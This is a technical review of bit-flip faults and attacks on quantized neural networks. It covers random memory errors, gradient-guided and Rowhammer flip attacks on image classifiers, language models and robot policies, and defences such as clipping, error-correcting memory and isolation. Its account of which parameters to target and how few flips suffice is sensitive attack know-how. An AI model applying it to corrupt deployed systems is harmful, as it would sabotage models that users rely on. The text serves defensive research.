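Most processors store signed integers in two's complement, where the top bit counts as a negative number. An N-bit weight with bits b_0 to b_(N−1) has the integer value

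−2^(N−1) · b_(N−1) + Σ 2^i · b_i, with i running from 0 to N − 2.

For example, 85 is 01010101, or 64 + 16 + 4 + 1. Flipping the top bit adds −128 and gives −43. Flipping each of the other seven bits instead, from highest to lowest, gives 21, 117, 69, 93, 81, 87 and 84. If the largest weight in the layer is 1, stored as 127, the worst of these flips turns a weight of 0.669 into −0.339.

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has the same eight exponent bits but only seven fraction bits. In both formats an ordinary number equals

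± (1 + fraction) · 2^(E − 127),

where E is the integer in the exponent bits. For 0.669, E is 126, or 01111110. Flipping its top bit makes E 254, which multiplies the weight by 2^128 and turns 0.669 into about 2.3 × 10^38. The same flip turns a weight of exactly 1 into infinity. One such weight swamps every other term in its sum, and later layers may then produce only infinities or NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result.

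The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2. As long as it stays 0, no other single flip can push the weight out of that range. All the enormous jumps therefore come from one bit in 16 in BF16, and one in 32 in the longer format. A program could catch them without quantization, by rejecting any weight of 2 or more. An integer format makes this check unnecessary because it has no way to write such a number. The protection comes from the limited range, and a coarser grid adds nothing to it:

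| Bits per weight | Largest change from one flip | Average change over all bit positions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.01 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

Relative to the largest weight, a random bit flip changes a 4-bit weight about twice as much on average as an 8-bit weight, because a 4-bit weight has no low bits whose flips barely change the value. But a 4-bit weight also has half as many bits that can flip, so the two effects almost cancel if every bit is equally likely to fail.

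### Random flips

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) compared full-precision and 8-bit weights using ResNet-18 on ImageNet. At full precision, flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight made the network fail. At 8 bits, 100 random flips reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because the bit position was chosen in the first case and random in the second. But 100 random flips in 32-bit weights would have a 96 per cent chance of hitting the highest exponent bit of at least one weight, so the conclusion would hardly change.

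*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast in a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Ten or more random flips in BF16 weights produced NaNs, while 300 random flips in 8-bit weights changed the movements by about 0.5% of their usual size.

An 8-bit network is much safer from accidental bit flips than its floating-point original, except in any biases or other parameters it keeps at high precision. Quantization has no advantage this clear against any other disturbance. However, the advantage applies to typical flips, and an attacker can search for unusually harmful ones.

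### Chosen flips at 8, 6 and 4 bits

Rakin, He and Fan assumed an attacker who knows the weights and has a small sample of inputs. They used the network's gradients to search for bits to flip. Quantizing ResNet-18 to 8 bits lowered its accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8 to 69.5 per cent. Flipping 13 of its 93 million weight bits then cut accuracy to 0.1 per cent, which is what guessing would give. AlexNet, an older classifier, took 17 flips, and ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 took 11 each. All these figures are medians of five runs.

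A single bit flip can make a full-precision network fail. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers raised the number of flips an attacker needs to about a dozen. To test whether using fewer bits would raise that number further, Rakin and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10 at three bit widths and counted the flips needed to push accuracy below 11 per cent. The table gives the median of five runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

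| Network | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 10 (7–17) | 11 (8–13) | 7 (7–12) |
| ResNet-32 | 12 (8–31) | 12 (9–23) | 14 (10–17) |
| ResNet-44 | 11 (6–22) | 15 (13–17) | 15 (14–50) |
| ResNet-56 | 18 (16–22) | 17 (16–21) | 21 (9–24) |

They saw no obvious relation between bit width and the number of flips. For ResNet-20, the five runs took 7, 10, 10, 12 and 17 flips at 8 bits; 8, 8, 11, 12 and 13 at 6 bits; and 7, 7, 7, 8 and 12 at 4 bits. Clean accuracy was about 92 per cent at all three widths. The other three networks took slightly more flips at 4 bits than at 8, but the ranges overlap, and a difference of two to four flips would hardly matter to an attacker.

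Rakin and colleagues thought that their attack could not push accuracy below the level of guessing, because the same faulty weights are used for every image. Yan and colleagues later searched over analog weights and found one set of deviations that reduced accuracy to zero, so guessing-level accuracy cannot be a general limit. However, they could change every weight, and a few bit flips may not be enough to do the same.

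Resistance does increase below 4 bits. In *T-BFA*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-20 with the more specific aim of making it give every image the same chosen label. This took an average of 6.0 flips at 8 bits, 6.2 at 6 bits, 4.4 at 4 bits and 37.6 at 2 bits. Redirecting only the images of one class took 2.2, 2.0, 4.0 and 17.6 flips at the same four widths. The added resistance came with a modest loss of clean accuracy, from 92.9 per cent at 8 bits to 90.3 per cent at 2 bits.

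The likely reason is that the effect of a flip depends on its size relative to the other weights. An 8-bit range has to cover the largest weight in a layer, and most weights are much smaller. If the weights follow a bell curve and the largest lies five standard deviations from zero, flipping a top bit moves a weight by about six times the average weight's size. In a binary network, all the weights in a group have the same size, and a flip moves a weight by twice that size. Relative to the rest of the weighted sum, this changes the sum about a third as much as flipping a top bit does in the 8-bit network.

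### Binary networks

Rakin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *RA-BNN*, report a much larger exception to the 2019 result. They counted the flips needed to bring ResNet-20 down to the level of guessing on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 92.7 | 28 |
| Binary weights | 89.0 | 89 |
| Binary weights and activations | 82.3 | 1,080 |

Binary weights alone tripled the number of flips, roughly as expected from the comparison of weight sizes. Making the activations binary as well multiplied the number of flips by another twelve and lowered clean accuracy by almost seven points.

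The table's baseline of 28 flips is less certain than it looks. Elsewhere in the same paper, an 8-bit ResNet-20 with slightly lower clean accuracy needed only 20 flips, and the 2019 runs needed between 7 and 17. Small differences between networks, training runs and stopping points can evidently change the count by a factor of two or three, but the rise from 28 to 1,080 is far larger than that.

*T-BFA* had already tested binary weights, which five of its six authors had proposed as a defence earlier in 2020. The targeted attacks still succeeded, with about five times as many flips as at 8 bits:

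| Aim of the attack | Flips at 8 bits | Flips with binary weights |
|---|---|---|
| Send every image to one class | 5.2 | 35.5 |
| Send one class to another | 4.4 | 17 |
| The same, sparing the other classes | 3.6 | 16 |

In the last case, the attack redirected 98 per cent of inputs from the chosen class, while the network kept 73 per cent accuracy on the remaining classes. Someone who checked only overall accuracy might attribute the loss to a cause other than the attack.

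If a network's activations are binary too, they could limit the damage from bit flips, since a faulty weight can at most switch a neuron's output between two values. They could also make the network look more robust than it is by masking the gradient that guides the attack's search, as they did in the experiments with adversarial inputs. In 2019, Rakin and colleagues argued that masking did not affect their attack, because they computed gradients directly at the quantized weights. That argument does not cover a network that also rounds its activations to two values.

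*RA-BNN* shows that the ordinary search missed smaller sets of flips that break the network. A targeted search looks for flips that make the network assign all images to one class, which also reduces accuracy to about 10 per cent. It broke the fully binary ResNet-20 with 529 flips, whereas the ordinary search used 1,080. On a fully binary ResNet-18, the targeted search reduced accuracy to 11 per cent with 1,545 flips, while the ordinary search had reduced it to 17.7 per cent after 5,000. On VGG, both searches needed about 2,150 flips.

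Even the lower counts are far above those for the 8-bit versions, which failed after 6 to 34 flips. Fully binary networks are therefore much harder to break with the attacks tried so far. It is unknown how much of the difference would remain under a search designed for binary activations. A useful test would be to find damaging flips in a copy of the network with smoother activations and then apply them to the binary original.

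Rakin and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy by adding channels during training. On ImageNet, after 5,000 flips, the accuracy of the ordinary binary ResNet-18 fell from 51.9 to 4.3 per cent, while that of the enlarged one fell from 60.9 to 37.1 per cent. The enlarged network needs 73 million weight bits, compared with 12 million for the ordinary one and 94 million for an 8-bit ResNet-18. It therefore gives up most of the memory savings of a binary network and is still eight points less accurate than the 8-bit version.

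The paper describes a network that withstands 5,000 flips as completely defended, because an attacker who needs 95 hours to make 91 flips would need about seven months to make 5,000. But this rate comes from an attack on strongly protected memory, and a loss of 24 points on ImageNet would be a serious failure in most products. The added channels also did not help against every attack. The targeted search broke the enlarged ResNet-20 with 226 flips, but needed 529 to break the smaller binary one.

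### Why the quantization scheme matters more than the bit width

Lowering a memory's supply voltage saves energy but makes some of its cells return wrong bits. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the memory could use about 30 per cent less energy if the network tolerated errors in 1 per cent of its bits. Common error-correcting codes can repair only one wrong bit per 64-bit word, and at a 1 per cent error rate, 13.5 per cent of words would contain two or more.

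*Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) extended this work to bit flips chosen by an attacker. Its main network for CIFAR-10 had 5.5 million weights, so flipping 1 per cent of the network's bits at 8-bit precision changes about 440,000 bits. The paper reports test error, the share of test images that a network gets wrong. Random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes gives a test error of 90 per cent.

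The first experiments varied small details of the quantization scheme. Each of the table's three middle rows adds one change to the scheme in the row above. The weights of the two 4-bit networks were also clipped to a narrow range during training.

| Scheme | Clean error (%) | Error with 0.05% of bits flipped (%) | Error with 0.5% of bits flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, one range for the whole network | 4.6 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
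| 8 bits, one range per layer | 4.4 | 5.5 | 24.8 |
| plus a range fitted to the smallest and largest weight | 4.4 | 6.5 | 40.8 |
| plus unsigned integers | 4.4 | 7.0 | 17.0 |
| plus rounding to the nearest integer | 4.3 | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| 4 bits, fractions cut off | 5.8 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| 4 bits, rounding to the nearest integer | 5.3 | 5.8 | 7.7 |

Clean accuracy does not predict these differences. The first difference arises because, when all layers share one range, a flipped top bit in a layer with small weights can produce a weight as large as the largest in the network. Giving each layer its own range prevents this.

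Stutz and colleagues say unsigned integers help because the sign bit of a signed integer no longer matches the sign of the weight when the range is off-centre. But flipping the top bit moves a weight by 128 steps in either encoding, so something else probably contributes. Rounding has the most surprising effect. Training can compensate for cutting off fractions instead of rounding them as long as no bits flip, but the 4-bit network that used this method failed completely when bits were flipped.

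A comparison of bit widths can easily measure the effect of such details instead. The first 8-bit scheme had an error of 90.7 per cent and the last 4-bit scheme 7.7 per cent, so someone who compared only these two might credit the coarser grid for the lower error. When Stutz and colleagues used the same scheme and the same training at both widths, 4 bits did slightly worse than 8. The next table gives errors in per cent.

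| Training | 8 bits, clean | 8 bits, 1% of bits flipped | 4 bits, clean | 4 bits, 1% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping, one limit for all layers | 4.8 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| Clipping, a limit for each layer | 5.0 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Limit for each layer, plus training on random flips | 4.6 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 6.7 |

The 4-bit networks also had only half as many flips, because they have half as many bits. With the last method and an equal number of flips, the error was 5.6 per cent at 8 bits and 6.7 per cent at 4 bits.

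### Clipping and training on bit errors

Without clipping, the best 8-bit scheme had an error of 32 per cent when 1 per cent of its bits flipped. Clipping with one limit for all layers cut this to 9 per cent, and a separate limit for each layer cut it to 7 per cent. Halving every weight in a layer also halves the effect of each flip, so the relative error stays the same, and smaller weights alone do not explain why clipping works.

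Stutz and colleagues attribute the gain from clipping to redundancy. Training pushes a network to give the correct class a much higher score than the others. If every weight must stay small, the network can produce such scores only by using many weights together, so one faulty weight matters less. To test this, they trained the network to be less confident, with a target of 0.9 instead of 1 for the correct class. With the same clipping and 1 per cent of bits flipped, the error was 29 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the target of 1, as expected from their explanation.

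Training with random flips in the weights reduced the error a little further. The flips have to be new at each step, because a network trained on one fixed pattern, with 2.5 per cent of bits flipped, had an error of 7.4 per cent on that pattern but 61.6 per cent on random ones. Training on random flips also worked for error patterns measured on two real memory chips, including one whose faults lined up in columns.

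Bit flips in the activations or the input image raise the error more than flips in the weights. With per-layer clipping and 0.1 per cent of bits flipped, the error was 5.4 per cent for flips in the weights, 7.4 per cent for flips in the activations and 10.8 per cent for flips in the input image. Training against all three at once doubled the error without flips, from 4.6 to 9.2 per cent. A chip that stores weights, activations and inputs in the same low-voltage memory is therefore less protected than the results for weights alone suggest.

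Stutz and colleagues then chose the flips deliberately, allowing at most one per weight, and kept the worst result from 80 runs of their attack:

| Training of the 8-bit network | Clean error (%) | 160 flips (%) | 320 flips (%) | 640 flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scheme alone | 4.9 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| Clipping | 5.3 | 20.5 | 60.8 | 83.9 |
| Clipping and random flips | 5.4 | 14.7 | 33.9 | 80.4 |
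| Clipping and chosen flips | 5.5 | 15.2 | 26.2 | 77.4 |

Training on chosen flips kept the error at 26.22 per cent under 320 flips, compared with 91.18 per cent for the best quantization scheme alone. Rakin and colleagues had tried a simpler version of this training in 2019 and found it did not help. In Stutz and colleagues' tests, training on random flips did nearly as well as training on chosen ones, perhaps because it exposed the network to hundreds of thousands of flips at a time.

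Most of the protection was gone at 640 flips, although similar networks tolerate far more random flips. One had an error of only 9.4 per cent when a pattern of bit errors measured on a chip flipped 2.75 per cent of the network's bits, or about 1.2 million.

The results also depended on the attack. With 320 flips, the 2019 attack raised the error to 15.5 per cent for the network trained on chosen flips and 25.0 per cent for the clipped network. Stutz and colleagues' own attack raised it to 26.2 and 60.8 per cent respectively. The way a network rescales its activations also made a large difference. With 160 flips from the 2019 attack, the clipped network had an error of 89 per cent when it used batch normalization, a common method that computes averages over many images, and 15 per cent when it used group normalization, which computes them within each image.

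Under the 2019 attack, Stutz and colleagues' 8-bit network trained on random flips needed an average of 2,253 flips before its error passed 90 per cent, more than the fully binary ResNet-20 needed. The two networks differ in design and size, so the figures cannot be used to rank the two defences, but they show that a designer can make a network much harder to break without reducing its weights to one bit, and with far less loss of clean accuracy.

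### Language models in 16 and 8 bits

In *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026), three large language models were as vulnerable to a few wrong weights as the image classifiers, despite having 8 to 14 billion weights each. The table compares an earlier attack that makes a model useless with a new one that makes it give false answers to two factual questions.

| Model | Flips to make it useless, 8 bits / BF16 | Flips for false answers, 8 bits / BF16 |
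|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1 / 1 | 13 / 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 / 1 | 4 / 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2 / 2 | 7 / 7 |

The single flip did slightly less damage to the 8-bit Qwen3-8B, which still answered 29 per cent of trivia questions correctly, while the BF16 version answered none. The 8-bit model still solved 81 per cent of school mathematics problems after the attack that planted false answers, so a user might not notice anything wrong.

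Guo and colleagues' counts show almost no difference between 8-bit and BF16 models in the number of flips needed for an attack, although they write that 8-bit models typically take more. This may be because both attacks use only flips that keep a weight within the range of the other weights in its layer, since a weight of 10^38 can crash the program. This restriction rules out exactly the flips that integer weights protect against. With those flips excluded, a BF16 weight is about as exposed as an 8-bit one, which supports the view that the benefit of integers comes from their limited range.

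The counts for false answers are weaker evidence than they look. In those tests, Guo and colleagues flipped bits only in the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into words. They quantized the models with BitsAndBytes, a library that normally leaves this layer in 16 bits. Unless they changed that setting, the flips were in 16-bit weights in both versions, so the counts should be similar whatever effect quantization has.

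### Robot policies at 8 and 4 bits

Unlike a classifier, which handles each image separately, a robot acts on each faulty output and has to continue from wherever it ends up. Gao and colleagues studied this in simulation with models that control a robot arm. One model, OpenVLA, picks each movement from a list of 256 values per coordinate, much as a language model picks words. Another, π0, starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement in ten steps.

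| Model | Weights | Success without flips (%) | Flips until every trial failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 8 bits | 88.9 | 3 |
| OpenVLA | 4 bits | 76.7 | 2 |
| π0 | 8 bits | 56.7 | about 100 |
| π0 | 4 bits | about the same | about 100 |

Going from 8 to 4 bits made no useful difference to how many flips it took to make either model fail. OpenVLA failed after one fewer flip at 4 bits, but its success rate before the attack was also lower. Model design mattered far more, since π0 took about thirty times as many flips as OpenVLA at 8 bits. A better attack could narrow that gap, because an earlier version of the search needed about 1,000 flips to stop π0 and the final version needed about 100.

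Random flips again did little harm. After 300 of them, the 8-bit OpenVLA succeeded in 80 per cent of trials, against 88 per cent without flips in the same test. The three chosen flips changed each movement only modestly, but the errors added up over about 200 movements. A manufacturer who compared individual movements before and after a fault could therefore underestimate the danger. On a set of longer tasks, one chosen flip made every trial fail.

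Gao and colleagues also tested the equivalent of 100 chosen flips on a real robot arm by editing the weights of a related model in software. The arm placed a block in a bowl in 14 of 20 trials with the original weights, 16 of 20 with 100 random flips and none with the chosen flips. The random flips were spread over all bit positions, while 96 of the chosen ones were in the sign bit, so part of the difference in success comes from the size of the changes rather than their location in the model.

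In OpenVLA, the damaging bits were concentrated in one early layer with 3.1 per cent of the weights. When Gao and colleagues made that layer unchangeable and repeated the search on the rest, the model still succeeded in 80 per cent of trials after 3 flips and in 60 per cent after 100. When they instead protected about the same number of randomly chosen weights, it succeeded in 10 per cent of trials after 3 flips. The same approach failed for π0, where they protected 14 per cent of the weights in the part that generates movements but the search still found enough damaging bits elsewhere.

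## Bit flips induced in real memory

In most of the attacks described so far, researchers changed the bits in software, where any bit can flip. In real memory, Rowhammer can flip only cells that leak charge unusually easily, and their positions differ from chip to chip. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, tested 128 megabytes of an older memory module and found that 0.036 per cent of the cells could flip. Memory is divided into pages of 4 kilobytes. An attacker who needs to flip one particular bit in a page will almost certainly find a page with a weak cell in the right place somewhere in 128 megabytes, but the chance drops to 3 per cent if two particular bits in the same page must flip.

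The success of a physical attack therefore depends heavily on how many different bits would greatly reduce accuracy if flipped. A full-precision network has a great many such bits. The weights of an 8-bit network have far fewer, but the network also contains some numbers that are not quantized to 8 bits, and those contain many such bits.

### Full-precision networks in graphics memory

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, flipped each bit of LeNet, a small digit classifier, one at a time. At full precision, 49 per cent of its parameters had at least one bit whose flip reduced accuracy by more than a tenth. After they converted the parameters in all layers to 8 bits, none did. They simulated Rowhammer rather than carrying it out, using records of weak cells in real memory chips.

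*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) physically flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card. It attacked five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights, using four weak memory cells and making 50 attempts per cell and network. Each attempt flipped a bit in a different weight. Two of the cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight. For each of these cells, the most damaging flip cut average accuracy from 71 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. ResNet-50 fell from 80.3 to 0.02 per cent. The other two cells lined up with fraction bits, and no flip there lowered accuracy by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

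In this 16-bit format, setting the top exponent bit normally multiplies a weight by 65,536. The two harmful cells would change an 8-bit integer much less, because both flip the second-highest bit of a byte, which is worth 64 steps, or about half the largest weight. The experiment did not include quantized networks. It found no damaging flip for 32-bit weights, but only because none of the weak cells lined up with the top exponent bit of those weights. A longer search would probably find a cell that does.

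The card's error correction was switched off. In July 2025 NVIDIA urged customers to switch it on, The Hacker News (2025) reported. The advice also covered Jetson, NVIDIA's small computers for edge devices, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that Rowhammer can overwhelm error correction on such cards. NVIDIA now recommends combining error correction with memory isolation and error monitoring, according to a security notice from OSG (2026).

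### Physical attacks on 8-bit weights

In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) made the first physical attack on quantized networks. Random flips again did little harm, so they searched the 8-bit weights for the most damaging bits that the memory could flip. Flipping 2 to 24 of these bits reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing for 12 combinations of network and dataset.

This attack needs the exact weights, some test data and very precise flips. Extra flips outside the chosen set reduced the damage. It also needs many weak cells. The module Yao and colleagues used had about 600,000. When they assumed a thousandth as many, the attack still worked on AlexNet and VGG-11 but failed on ResNet-20 and VGG-16.

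An attacker can also do harm without lowering overall accuracy much. Tol and colleagues physically flipped ten of the 2.2 million bits of a ResNet-20. The network then assigned more than 90 per cent of images carrying a certain pattern to a class the researchers had chosen, while still classifying about 90 per cent of ordinary images correctly.

### What an 8-bit model leaves unquantized

Image classifiers usually keep their biases at 32 bits to preserve accuracy, and language models similarly keep their normalization weights at higher precision. A normalization layer rescales the activations to a standard size and then multiplies each channel by a learned weight. The official model files for Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 store these weights in floating point, because rounding them could make the calculation unstable and would save almost no memory.

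Abumandour and colleagues studied six image and audio networks and four language models, all with 8-bit weights. The quantized parts contained 90.3 to 99.8 per cent of the parameter bits in the image and audio networks, and over 99.96 per cent in the language models.

The few remaining bits can do a lot of damage. A bias has the same step size as the products it joins, which is the step size of the weights times that of the activations. If both are 1/127, the step size of the bias is 1/16,129, and a bias of 0.5 becomes an integer of about 8,065. That number would fit into 14 bits, but the format has 32. Flipping bit k changes the bias by

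2^k / 16,129,

which is more than 1 for 18 of the 32 bits and about 66,600 for the second-highest. A 32-bit bias is an integer too, but it lacks the narrow range that protects 8-bit weights. After such a flip, the channel's output goes to one end of its 8-bit range and stays there whatever the input.

The step size and zero point are also sensitive, because every weight that shares them changes when they do. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) gives their share of a layer's bits as

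(B_Z + B_S) / (n·B_w + B_Z + B_S),

where n is the number of weights and B_w, B_Z and B_S are the bits used for a weight, the zero point and the step size. For 10,000 8-bit weights with an 8-bit zero point and a 32-bit step size, this is 40 bits out of 80,040, or 0.05 per cent. A random flip will rarely land there, but one that does can corrupt the whole layer.

### Spread flips and aimed flips

Abumandour and colleagues first measured the effect of single random bit flips. In ResNet18, a flip in a high-precision part lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median loss from a flip in a quantized part was 0. The flip in the high-precision part changed 54 per cent of the network's activations by more than a tenth, while the flip in the quantized part changed only 1 per cent by that much.

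They then simulated an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its weights and flips random bits within the high-precision parts. Up to 32 flips reduced each image or audio network to chance in at least 89.8 per cent of runs, and up to 64 flips did the same to each language model in at least 81.5 per cent. Chance here means the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. On four of the networks, successful runs took a median of 2 to 4 flips, while the 2019 search by Rakin and colleagues needed 6 to 19, even though it uses the exact weights. The median was 14 on ResNet50 and 24 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most resistant language model.

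The language models took more flips to damage because their normalization weights are floating-point numbers, in which most flips hit the fraction bits and have little effect. In a 32-bit integer bias, a much larger share of the bits can do damage if flipped.

When the simulation spread up to 64 flips evenly over all the parameters, median accuracy hardly changed on most models. The exception was DS-CNN, a small network that recognizes spoken commands, whose accuracy fell to chance in 33.4 per cent of runs. It keeps 9.7 per cent of its parameter bits at high precision, so 64 random flips hit about six of those bits on average.

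Spread flips also reduced the language models to chance accuracy in up to 12.5 per cent of runs, more often than flips in the normalization weights can explain. These models keep less than 0.04 per cent of their bits at high precision, so 64 random flips have less than a 3 per cent chance of hitting one of those bits. Flips in the step sizes are a more likely cause. The 8-bit format used here stores a 16-bit floating-point step size for every 32 weights, so one bit in 17 belongs to a step size.

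Quantization still gives strong protection against random, evenly distributed flips. By Hong and colleagues' count, a random flip in the full-precision LeNet has at least a 1.5 per cent chance of causing serious damage, and 64 flips have at least a 63 per cent chance. Most 8-bit networks keep their accuracy after 64 random flips. Quantization gives much less protection against an attacker who targets the unquantized parts, often raising the number of flips needed from one to a handful.

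This also explains why Hong and colleagues found no dangerous bits in their 8-bit LeNet, because they quantized the parameters in every layer. In a binary version of LeNet, however, they found that 1 per cent of the parameters were vulnerable. Most of these were in the first and last layers, and their binary method leaves the first convolutional layer unquantized.

Quantizing the weights to fewer bits does not help, because the biases and normalization weights stay at high precision. With 6-bit and 4-bit versions of ResNet8, ResNet18 and Llama-3.2-3B, the aimed attack succeeded in 94.6 to 98.7 per cent of runs. Using fewer bits per weight also increases the unquantized share of the model's bits. If DS-CNN's quantized parts went from 8 bits to 4, its high-precision parts would make up almost 18 per cent of the bits instead of 9.7, and random flips would hit them more often.

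Retraining a network while it is in use changes its weights, which spoils an attack based on particular weight values, but it does not move the biases. Abumandour and colleagues retrained the six image and audio networks for 50 passes through the data and flipped up to four bits at the start of each pass. Four of the networks fell to chance accuracy in every run. ResNet18 and ResNet50 recovered some accuracy between flips but still ended at averages of 16.4 and 24.6 per cent, down from about 95.

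### The attack on a real machine

Abumandour and colleagues also carried out the attack on real hardware, an Intel server whose memory had the standard built-in protection against Rowhammer. The attacking program had no special privileges and no access to the model file. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the average number of bit flips that landed in the targeted parameters.

| Model | Before | Median after attack | Chance | Flips |
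|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 78.0 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| ResNet18 | 95.9 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 13.9 |
| ResNet50 | 96.1 | 13.4 | 11.2 | 10.0 |
| DenseNet121 | 82.2 | 11.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 |
| MobileNetV1 | 85.4 | 50.2 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| DS-CNN | 92.0 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Four language models | 56.5–63.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 125–130 |

Every model's accuracy ended within 2.2 points of chance. The language models received far more flips than in the simulation, because their normalization weights fill whole pages of memory and nearly every weak cell in those pages flips a bit in one of these weights. Some flips landed outside the model, but the program crashed in fewer than 3 per cent of runs.

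The server's memory had about 37 weak cells per million in the part they examined most closely. To test whether better memory would stop the attack, they simulated modules with only 0.01 weak cells per million. The aimed attack still reduced networks to chance accuracy in up to 84 per cent of runs, while three earlier attacks that need particular bits never succeeded. In a gigabyte of such memory, the probability of finding a weak cell in the right place is about 0.3 per cent if an attack needs one particular bit, but at least 95 per cent for the six networks they modelled if it can use any bit of any bias.

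### Range restriction and Aegis

Range restriction, which cuts off activations that exceed the largest values seen on normal inputs, helps full-precision networks considerably. Hong and colleagues used it to reduce the share of vulnerable parameters in AlexNet from 47 to 5 per cent without losing accuracy.

Range restriction did not change the success rate of the aimed attack in the 8-bit networks. Integer hardware already clips each layer's output, and in 91 per cent of the activation layers the added limits matched the existing ones. A faulty bias pushes its channel to the limit, and clipping leaves it there. Stricter limits for each channel lowered the success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8 to 66.5 per cent, but the rate stayed above 96 per cent on the other five networks.

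*Aegis* (2023) describes a defence that adds small classifiers, or exits, at several depths of a network and picks one at random to answer each input. A fault deep in the network then affects only some of the answers, so an attacker should need more flips. Against the 2019 search, the defence multiplied the number of flips needed by up to 38. Against the aimed attack on ResNet18, it raised the median number only from 4 to 6, and every run still reduced accuracy to chance. Most of the biases this attack targets are near the start of the network and feed at least eight of the nine exits. Training the added classifiers on the attack's flips raised the median to 10, but 99 per cent of runs still succeeded.

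### What the attacks require

All the physical attacks need a hostile program running on the same machine as the network, with access to the same vulnerable memory chips. Yao and colleagues and Tol and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the weights. Abumandour and colleagues assumed only that the attacker knows the architecture, which other researchers have recovered by observing a running network. Memory chips also vary greatly in how easily their bits flip. The 2025 graphics-memory attack caused no flips on an RTX 3080 laptop card or an A100 server card.

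A shared server can meet these conditions, and so can an edge computer that runs software from several suppliers. On a microcontroller that runs a single fixed program, an attacker normally cannot start a second one. This attack also cannot reach biases that an accelerator keeps in on-chip memory, although other researchers have caused faults in on-chip memory with lasers. Rowhammer cannot change the conductances in an analog in-memory chip, but any biases or step sizes that the chip fetches from ordinary memory would be as exposed as those in the table. Abumandour and colleagues ran their physical attack on only one server with two memory modules, so its success rate on other machines, including small edge devices, is unknown.

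## Choosing precision and protection for edge and in-memory hardware

Many small devices use chips that run only quantized networks. Besides Google's Edge TPU, Huckelberry and colleagues name Qualcomm's Hexagon NPU and the NE16 accelerator. They add that the makers of many such devices can hardly update the software after sale. Makers therefore have to choose which protection to build in before the device ships, and the right choice depends on the disturbances the device will face.

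| Disturbance | What quantization contributes | What else the device needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bit errors | Strong protection for integer weights, little for parameters kept at high precision | Error-correcting memory if errors are rare, training on bit errors if they are common | 12.5% more memory, or up to 0.8 points of accuracy at 8 bits and 2 points at 4 bits |
| Aimed bit flips | About a dozen flips needed instead of one, but often only two to four if the attacker aims at high-precision parameters | Memory that other programs cannot disturb | 7% more memory on average with one method, up to 50% with another |
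| Adversarial inputs | No dependable protection | Adversarial training | About six points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Analog variation | No dependable protection | Training with noise, write-verify, a test of every chip | Up to about two points of accuracy, slower programming, seconds of testing per chip |

Stutz and colleagues measured the accuracy lost by training on bit errors. Their CIFAR-10 networks tolerated enough errors for the memory to run at a lower voltage, which saved about 20 per cent of its energy at 8 bits and 30 per cent at 4 bits. A designer who needs to save energy may therefore want this training despite the lost accuracy. The alternative is to train each network for the faults of one chip, but that requires measuring every memory array at every voltage, and the resulting network fails on other fault patterns.

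The cost of adversarial training is Costa and Pinto's figure for an 8-bit network.

Going from 8 bits to 4 does not reliably protect a network against any of the four disturbances, so designers should choose the bit width based on accuracy, memory and energy.

### Error-correcting memory and isolation

The usual error-correcting code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. It corrects one wrong bit per word and detects two. If each bit is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that a 64-bit word holds two or more errors is

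1 − (1 − p)^64 − 64 · p · (1 − p)^63.

At a bit error rate of 1 per cent, 13.5 per cent of words have too many errors to repair, as Stutz and colleagues report, or 16 per cent counting errors in the check bits. A network with 5.5 million 8-bit weights fills 687,500 words, so about 92,500 of them would be beyond repair. At an error rate of 0.01 per cent, the number falls to about 14. A device can reload 14 damaged words from permanent storage, but not 92,500 every time it runs. Error correction therefore suits memory at its normal voltage, while low-voltage memory needs a network trained to tolerate errors.

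The code is weaker against an attacker, who can aim several flips at one word. According to Abumandour and colleagues, most other defences against bit-flip attacks protect only the weights. One error-correcting scheme leaves the 32-bit biases unprotected. Other defences check the highest bits of the weights, or plant decoy weights to attract the attacker's search.

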